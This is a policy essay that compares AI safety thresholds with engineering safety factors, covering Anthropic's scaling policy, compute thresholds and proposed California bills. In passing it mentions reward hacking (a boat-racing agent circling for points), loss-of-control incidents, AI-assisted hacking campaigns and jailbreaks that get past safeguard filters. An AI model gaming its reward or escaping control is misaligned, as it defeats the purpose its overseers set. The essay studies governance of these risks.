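| Strength of safeguards | Attackers get through more often than the red team did | Red teams and rewards for reported flaws |
| Number and skill of attackers | More people try, or better ones | Police records and suspicious accounts |

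In engineering terms, safeguards correspond to strength, and the other four quantities add to the load. A rule that applied its entire safety margin to test scores would repeat the mistake in CP114, the old British concrete code, which applied its entire safety factor to the materials and none to the wind load.

### From 4 hours to 15.6

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer's new model completes tasks of 4 hours, which looks comfortably low. The rule then makes the developer multiply by 1.5 for elicitation, 2 for growth before the next test and 1.3 for test error:

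4 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.3 = 15.6 hours

The model narrowly passes. If the committee had chosen 1.6 for elicitation instead of 1.5, the design value would be 16.6 hours and the model would fail. Steel beams sometimes pass narrowly too, but the engineers who chose the factors for steel had measured how much real beams vary. Nobody can yet measure the elicitation gap precisely enough to tell 1.5 from 1.6.

Separate factors let a developer see what it could change. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a factor of 2 covers four months of growth. Testing every six months would need a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, and the design value would rise to 22 hours. Testing every two months would need a factor of only 1.4, and the design value would fall to 11 hours. A developer that failed could therefore pass by testing more often, an option it could not see from a single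 margin.

Multiplying the factors may also be too cautious. Suppose the true value of each has only a 5% chance of exceeding the factor used, and the middle estimates are 1.2 for elicitation, 1.5 for growth and 1.0 for test error. If the three vary independently, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model's ability before the next test has a 5% chance of exceeding about 11.3 hours and about a 1 in 430 chance of exceeding 15.6 hours. The American building code avoids this excess by not combining extreme wind with the full load from people and furniture.

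But the AI quantities may well peak together. A new way of prompting models would both widen the elicitation gap and speed up growth. If all three quantities always moved together, 15.6 hours would be the right value for a 5% risk. The correct figure is between 11.3 and 15.6 hours, depending on how closely the errors are linked, and a committee would have no data on that.

Attackers and safeguards come in earlier, when the committee chooses the cutoff. The earlier calculation, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year, ten attempts and safeguards that fail 1% of the time, allowed an attacker who gets through a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the committee allowed for three times as many attempts and five times as many failures, the tolerable chance would be

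10⁻⁴ ÷ (30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.000067

or about 1 in 15,000. Compared with this fifteenfold change, an argument over 1.5 or 1.6 for elicitation looks minor. Whoever wrote "16 hours" into the rule would already have settled the larger question, perhaps without saying so.

### Anthropic's factor of six

Anthropic used a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It said that it had designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as computation. Anthropic would retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

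The two numbers fit together. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could be at most four times further on by the next, which left

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

before it reached the dangerous level. That remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover everything else, including test error, weak elicitation and the training that went on while the testers worked.

How long the buffer would last depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains a different threshold with an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. Effective compute would grow by the last factor of 1.5 in about 2.2 months at the slower pace and 1.1 months at the faster one. A 2025 version of the policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests, so a buffer that was adequate one year could leave almost no time beyond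 testing the next.

Anthropic planned for the possibility that the buffer was wrong. If a test triggered and the company lacked the required security, it would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones proved too cautious, but if the model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. The policy did not derive the factor of six from a tolerable risk. The factor was an old-style margin, like the 5/3 on steel, but without a long record of use to support it.

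### The model that did not trigger a test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was an early test case for the fourfold rule. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of problems on an internal test of coding with tools, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the last model to go through the full set of safety tests. But its effective compute was less than four times that of Claude 3 Opus, so the policy did not require another full round of tests.

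Anthropic ran safety tests anyway, covering weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the British government's AI institute tested a nearly final version of the model. Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" beforehand and planned to call together a council of staff and outside experts if the model exceeded any of them, which it did not. The results were reassuring, but they depended on Anthropic doing more than its rule required.

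The mismatch probably arises from how effective compute was measured. The 2023 policy suggested tracking it through a model's loss, which in Kaplan's figures hardly changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet while ability grew. A fourfold rule based on loss would have treated those models as practically the same. The three-monthly test existed to catch this sort of gain, so the testing schedule provided more of the protection than the fourfold threshold.

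### What replaced the number

Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject area, the company did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts, and judged that this posed little risk while abilities were growing smoothly.

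In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer, saying that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be. It still required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still measures gains from later training and prompting in calendar time because the company had no better unit.

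Version 2.2 based the margin on an argument. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast, with headroom in case somebody stole the model and developed it further. If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the line. Anthropic also used a set of easier tasks as an early marker. A model that could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours could not replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic did not need to test for that ability. A marker like this gives a margin only until models pass it. By February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the junior-researcher threshold was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

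An unstated margin is also easy to misread. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, a critic complains that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus treated a danger threshold as only a warning line. A commenter who writes as one of the company's staff calls this a difference in terminology. With the invented figures above, a model at 14 hours is alarming if 16 hours is the dangerous level, but not if 16 hours already includes a sixfold buffer. In that case, a developer that added another margin would be counting the same uncertainty twice.

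The third version, from February 2026, dropped most of the remaining numbers. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

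As of July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

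Structural engineers moved from judgement towards calibrated safety factors as their data improved, whereas Anthropic replaced its factor with a case-by-case argument after finding that it lacked the data. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It adds that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

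### Estimating the parts

A safety margin has to be measured from a target. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggests tying safety levels to yearly probabilities. A company might set its higher level at a risk of 10⁻⁴ before safeguards and its lower level at 10⁻⁶. This factor of 100 would ensure that the milder precautions start long before the stronger ones become necessary. The margin is explicit and simple, but someone would have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk to apply it.

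*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, tries to reduce the guesswork in such estimates. Some companies' thresholds already contain figures. Magic, which builds coding models, counts a model as critical if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws by a factor of ten. But the paper finds that many thresholds are based only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to harm.

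The paper's remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts fill in the probabilities from benchmarks, red teams and crime reports, and changing one updates those that depend on it. The paper's example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, which it breaks into parts such as realism, targeting, automation and volume.

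A tiny network with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that 40% of phishing messages are convincing without AI and 80% with it. A convincing message fools 10% of recipients and a clumsy one 2%:

Without AI: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052

With AI: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084

AI makes each phishing message about 1.6 times as effective. If it also lets criminals send three times as many messages, they steal nearly five times as many passwords. More of the increase comes from volume than from better writing, so a test of how well the model writes would miss most of the danger.

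The method suits phishing because phishing attacks happen constantly, so researchers can compare the network's predictions with real outcomes. A network for engineered pandemics would have the same structure, but most of its values would be guesses. The Berkeley paper does not propose a definitive threshold, even for phishing.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, says a company should state the most risk it will accept and then set thresholds for pairs of measurable values. A code committee works in the same order. One value in each pair indicates danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other indicates protection, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. If the danger value passes its threshold, the protection value must pass its own. The two values resemble an engineer's load and strength.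 SaferAI wants companies to justify each pair with a risk model and include a safety margin in the thresholds.

SaferAI reviewed 12 companies, and all score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. The median score for the whole review is 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The scores involve judgement and reflect what companies have written down, not how well they do it. Still, they suggest that companies could fix much more of their governance than their risk analysis by copying one another.

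Ziosi and colleagues sort such gaps into three groups: those where companies fail to apply methods that experts agree on, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where there is no scientific agreement. A regulator must wait for research only in the third case. The factors for elicitation and attackers seem to belong to this third group. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which a company could start doing now. Existing standards help little with either problem, since most predate general-purpose models.

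### Can accepted practice stand in for accidents?

The engineers who calibrated the American structural safety factors set their targets close to the reliability of existing designs, without using a record of collapses. An AI committee could take a similar approach, which would address the usual objection that AI has no record of catastrophes from which to work out failure rates. The committee could use one method to estimate the risk of each model that people already accept, and require new models to do no worse. Equally dangerous models would then at least face the same requirements.

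The difficulty is that ordinary buildings had carried real loads for decades, while most models are replaced within a year or two. Suppose 30 frontier models each run for a year without a catastrophe. With 95% confidence, the most that anyone could conclude is that the yearly rate per model is below about

3 ÷ 30 = 10%

Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ per year would take 30,000 years without an incident. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but a year without an incident from a model that could not have helped anyone build a weapon is no evidence about a model that can.

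Accepted practice in AI is also a moving reference point. SaferAI warns that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Anthropic's policy permits such arguments but requires an analysis of competitors and approval from its board and its oversight trust. A code committee that calibrated to thousands of existing buildings did not have to worry that the designers had recently relaxed their standards to keep up with one another.

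### A thousand copies of one flaw

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will usually defeat the others'. A company that runs many thousands of copies for a year therefore doesn't gain the huge amount of experience it would if the copies failed independently.

If 1,000 buildings of different designs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, one fails each year on average, and more than a few rarely fail together. If there are 1,000 copies of one AI model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody finds a flaw affecting them all, the individual risk and the average number of failures are the same. But in most years no copies fail, and in about one year out of 1,000 they all fail together, which is a catastrophe.

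Like copies of an AI model, structures can share flaws, as New Zealand's leaky houses did. The European structural code sets a higher reliability target where failure would do more harm. An AI rule could follow it by setting its target for all copies of a model combined. Evidence would still be scarce, because running 1,000 copies with the same flaws for a year provides much less information than 1,000 independent trials.

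### Attackers who study the rule

Engineers can use past weather to set a building's safety factor because the building code does not affect how much snow falls next winter. Attackers adapt to an AI system's safeguards and look for the weakest point, so past attacks are a less reliable basis for setting a safety margin.

Suppose that a red team tries ten ways around a model's safeguards. Nine succeed 1% of the time and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time. The average failure rate is

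(9 × 1% + 20%) ÷ 10 = 2.9%

The safeguards fail 20% of the time against an attacker who uses the tenth route, about seven times the average rate, and that attacker can tell others about it. A committee could base its safety factor on the worst known route, but the next attack may use an untested one, and data on past attacks cannot show how often the safeguards would fail against it. Anthropic expects its safeguards against amateur weapon-makers to hold but offers no guarantee, citing "continually adaptive attackers".

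Accepted practice is little help in calibrating a safety factor for attackers. A building that has stood for 50 years has been through most of what the weather can do, but a filter that has held for a year has been tested only against the attacks people thought of that year. The factor would have to be treated more like a bank's fraud-detection setting, which the bank adjusts as criminals change their methods, than like the factor of 1.6 for snow.

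### Factors with an expiry date

The American load factors barely changed for two decades after 1982. The Berkeley paper indicates how long a factor for attackers' skill might last. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November of that year, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. If a committee had spent 2025 measuring how much AI helped attackers, its figure would have been out of date when it was published.

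Structural engineers faced a slower version of this problem, and in the 1980 calibration they guarded against it by specifying where their factors applied. A committee writing AI rules could do the same now, for instance by stating that its factors hold only for six months and only for models with at most four times the effective compute of those it studied. Anthropic's old retesting rule makes more sense as a limit on how far a test result could be extended than as a measure of safety.

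AI developers can also treat uncertainties separately, by stating one allowance each for elicitation, growth and test error, even if all three are guesses. If an evaluator later elicits twice as much capability from the model, they will know that the elicitation allowance was wrong. If the developer had said only that the model was "sufficiently far from the threshold", the evaluator couldn't tell which guess was wrong.

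Unlike structural engineering, AI has no body of existing designs that people already have good reason to think safe. The engineers of 1980 could be wrong about the probability of failure and still produce sound buildings, because they had calibrated their factors against beams that worked. An AI committee would have no basis for its factors other than its probability estimates, so if the estimates were wrong, the factors would be too. A design value of 15.6 hours against a cutoff of 16 would then show that the developer had followed the rule, but the target risk behind the rule would still be a guess.

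## Who may change the number, and how the kinds of rule combine

A committee that bases an AI safety threshold on a guess will have to correct it as evidence arrives. The compute thresholds now in law are based on figures chosen in 2023, and many leading models already fall below the higher one. Critics say this proves that fixed numbers don't work for AI. Defenders reply that a number fails only when nobody updates it, so it matters who may change the number and how quickly.

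### When a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". It occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to finish the race. Instead, it learned to drive in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats.

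The article's closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American export control on supercomputers, which was meant to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and kept raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up:

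| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The last figure is about 436 times the first, so officials roughly doubled the threshold every year. But by the late 1990s, buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the threshold, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. After that, no threshold would have worked, because any value low enough to stop these buyers would also have blocked sales of ordinary computers. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006. According to the article, the measure had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

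Both sides of the argument about numbers can therefore cite this case. An update can fix a threshold set at the wrong level, but not one that measures the wrong thing. Compute thresholds have both problems to some degree. Officials can lower them to account for better training methods, but this helps much less with models that become more capable by reasoning for longer. As computing gets cheaper, a lower threshold also covers more of the small developers it was meant to exempt.

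The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. A statement of purpose also helps only if the rule's wording leaves a court room to interpret it. In 1992 Congress passed a law on digital music recorders, but its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not apply, although it knew this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A compute threshold would leave even less room for interpretation, since a judge could not read 10²⁶ as 10²⁵.

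### Powers to revise the thresholds

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a regulation the Commission makes itself under authority granted by the statute. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six. The Act requires the Commission to use this power when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

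As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in July, but none of the eight main changes listed in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, concerns the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare a small office from reviewing dozens of ordinary models, but it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

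An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the state's attorney general a similar power, to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology instead recommends each year whether to update the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and legislators do not have to follow its recommendations.

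The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify it. These criteria favour compute over test results, which are not available before training. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

The Californian route is slow even if legislators agree with the department. A bill that they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall over those 12 months by a factor of

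2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

If a threshold was right when the department recommended it, it would be nearly three times too high by the time it took effect. In Europe, the three months for objections would make it too high by a factor of only 2^(3/8), or about 1.3, though the Commission would also need time to prepare the change.

Agencies can move faster still. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department announced a new rule covering the modified chips. It waived the usual 30-day wait, and the rule took effect within a week. But the new rule came a year after the first, so an agency that can put a change into force quickly may still take a long time to decide on it.

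### Speed, certainty and lobbying

A developer may plan a training run for months and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so it has good reason to want stable rules. An agency could address much of this concern by applying a new threshold only to runs that start after it announces the change. Certainty also matters less for a scope trigger that leads to an assessment than for a limit that could keep a product off the market.

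Lobbying is harder to deal with. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Putting a number in a statute evidently does not protect it from lobbyists. They can concentrate on the drafting, and anyone who wants to change the number afterwards has to win the argument again. As better methods take leading models below a threshold, the delay in changing it benefits their developers.

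An agency would face lobbying too, probably more often and with fewer people watching. It could also use its power to weaken a rule. The United States lost its first compute threshold when a new president revoked the executive order that contained it. One compromise would be to let an agency tighten a threshold quickly but require a slower procedure, or a vote, to loosen it.

A formula could update the threshold without a new decision each time. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous year's largest run. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP. However, developers keep these figures secret, so the regulator would have to collect them and publish the resulting threshold. A single unusually large run of 10²⁸ FLOP would also raise the threshold tenfold and exempt most other developers.

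Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) defines the frontier without a number. It proposes that governments test "frontier-defining" models before release, because such models may have new abilities and less familiar risks. This wording won't go out of date, but officials would have to decide which models define the frontier, and developers would dispute their decisions. Like any moving definition, it would also stop covering models that stay dangerous after newer ones surpass them.

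### A standard solution and the right to prove another

Building codes limit the harm from a bad number by making it optional. Australia's National Construction Code sets performance requirements and also publishes "deemed-to-satisfy" provisions, detailed designs that count as meeting them. A builder can copy the published design or use tests, calculations, expert judgement or a direct comparison to show that a different design meets the requirements or is at least equivalent to the published one. England's stair guidance works similarly.

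People who want certainty can then follow the published dimensions, while others can use new methods that meet the performance requirement. If the dimensions become outdated, a good designer can avoid them without waiting for a committee to revise them.

SB 53 contains a small version of this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard can then meet that standard to comply with the state's reporting rules, but it breaks state law if it falls short. The office must withdraw the designation if the standards stop being equivalent.

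Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, because anyone can see that 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. Safeguards are not. Suppose that a published solution for a dangerous model is a filter that stops 99% of attacks, and that ten people a year attack it. One company prefers a filter that stops only 95%, but checks every user's identity:

Published solution: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a year

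Company's alternative: 2 × 0.05 = 0.1

The two are equivalent if identity checks reduce the number of attackers from ten to two. Testers can measure how well the filters work, but the reduction in attackers is the company's guess, and the company has a strong incentive to guess optimistically.

A published solution can also be wrong, as New Zealand's guidance on untreated pine was. For AI, the regulator would need to withdraw a solution as soon as somebody defeated it, and decide how long companies already relying on it had to replace it. If a universal jailbreak defeated the solution, they might have only days.

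### From principles to rules

Nobody can publish a good standard solution until developers have found one. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend changing the type of rule over time. Legislators would begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, though a few requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how developers applied the principles. Governments would urgently build their own expertise, and rules would probably become more specific as practice matured.

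For example, the law might at first require only that companies protect model weights adequately, while evaluators inspected what each company did. If the inspections showed that thefts failed wherever two employees had to approve any copying, the regulator could make two approvals compulsory.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this plan, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better for anyone who rejects them. Several still look sound: risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It is less clear that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Even METR's specialist reviewers could not be confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk. The assumption that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty is plausible for OpenAI, but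 less so for the smaller companies that a lower compute threshold would bring in.

SB 53 skipped much of the first stage because it does not set a standard for companies' frameworks or place observers inside the companies. Officials will therefore learn mostly what companies choose to publish or are required to report, which gives them little to base later rules on.

### California's new proposals

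The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which the state's Government Operations Agency recommended a much stronger system. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

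Two bills followed on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical incident would expand to include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

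AB 1 would also change who is covered. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending, though the threshold is a tenth of their sample figure. It would cover a rich laboratory with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test can miss.

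SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that large developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how much of their compute goes to reducing risk, to research and development, and to serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the compute used to build more capable systems, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

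These proposals mix the kinds of rule:

| Provision | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|
| AB 1: 10²⁵ FLOP and $100 million of yearly spending | Fixed numbers that decide who is covered |
| AB 1: reports within 24 hours or one hour | Fixed numbers used as deadlines |
| AB 1: risk assessments before use and release | Management-based |
| AB 1: emergency orders | Officials decide case by case |
| Agency report: a verified way to shut a model down | Close to an outcome, since the shutdown has to work |
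| Agency report: baseline standards | The state writes them later |
| SB 27: monthly compute reports | Disclosure |
| SB 27: compute caps and delays | Limits that an agency sets and moves |

Neither Bauer-Kahan nor the governor describes a maximum level of risk for a model. The largest shift is towards letting officials set limits later. Legislators removed a similar but far weaker power from SB 53 a year earlier. That power, which would have gone to the attorney general, covered only the definition of who had to file documents, whereas SB 27 would let an agency restrain research.

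The compute share is also a questionable number to limit. If the office capped research at 50% of a company's computing, a company with 100,000 chips could use 50,000 for research. If it then bought another 100,000 and used half of them to serve customers, it could double its research without exceeding the cap. Some computing is also hard to classify, because a model that answers customers may be producing training data for the next one. Mowshowitz reports that a supporter of AB 1 who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of these proportional caps. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but would not have backed one like SB 27 a year earlier for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

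Other bills would go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. All of these proposals may change or fail. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

### Two awkward models

Two hypothetical models would test any of these designs. In the first case, a start-up that spends $30 million a year on research uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model that can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. In the second, a company that spends billions uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large general-purpose model, and thorough tests find nothing dangerous.

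| Design | Small, dangerous model | Large, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Framework and published risk summary |
| AB 1 | Not covered | Risk assessment and embedded evaluators |
| SB 27 | Not covered | Developer may face compute caps |
| EU AI Act | Covered if the Commission designates it | Covered unless the developer wins an exemption |
| Government tests of frontier-defining models | Probably not covered | Covered only if officials think it defines the frontier |
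| Baseline standards for all AI companies | Covered | Covered |
| Outcome requirement for every developer | Release illegal without strong safeguards | Developer must show that it is safe |

Most of the designs place a tolerable burden on the large model's developer, who mainly has to pay for an unnecessary assessment. SB 27 is the exception. It would cap the company's research however harmless this particular model was, because the bill's purpose is to slow a company's progress towards its next model.

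The small model is the harder case because AB 1 would cut the compute threshold tenfold and still leave it at more than three times the compute used to train the model. If methods keep improving at the rate assumed earlier, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁴ in about 14 months, so AB 1's threshold could need another revision soon after it took effect. California's legislators anticipated this problem, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed.

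Adding triggers helps only if the law joins them in the right way. Suppose that a compute threshold misses 10% of dangerous models, a capability test misses 20%, and the two err independently. A law that covers any model caught by either would miss

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

A law that covers only models caught by both would miss

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

Under SB 53, a developer must exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue test before the heavier duties apply. This protects small firms but leaves a larger number of dangerous models outside those duties. European law is closer to a rule under which either trigger is enough, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU threshold.

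A capability trigger takes effect only after someone tests the model. To limit the cost, a regulator could require a cheap screening test from small developers and require expensive tests only for models with worrying results. The regulator would still depend on the developer to test its own model and report an unwelcome result honestly, or on an outsider to find the danger after release. If the developer had already published the weights, the state could order a shutdown but could not recall the copies.
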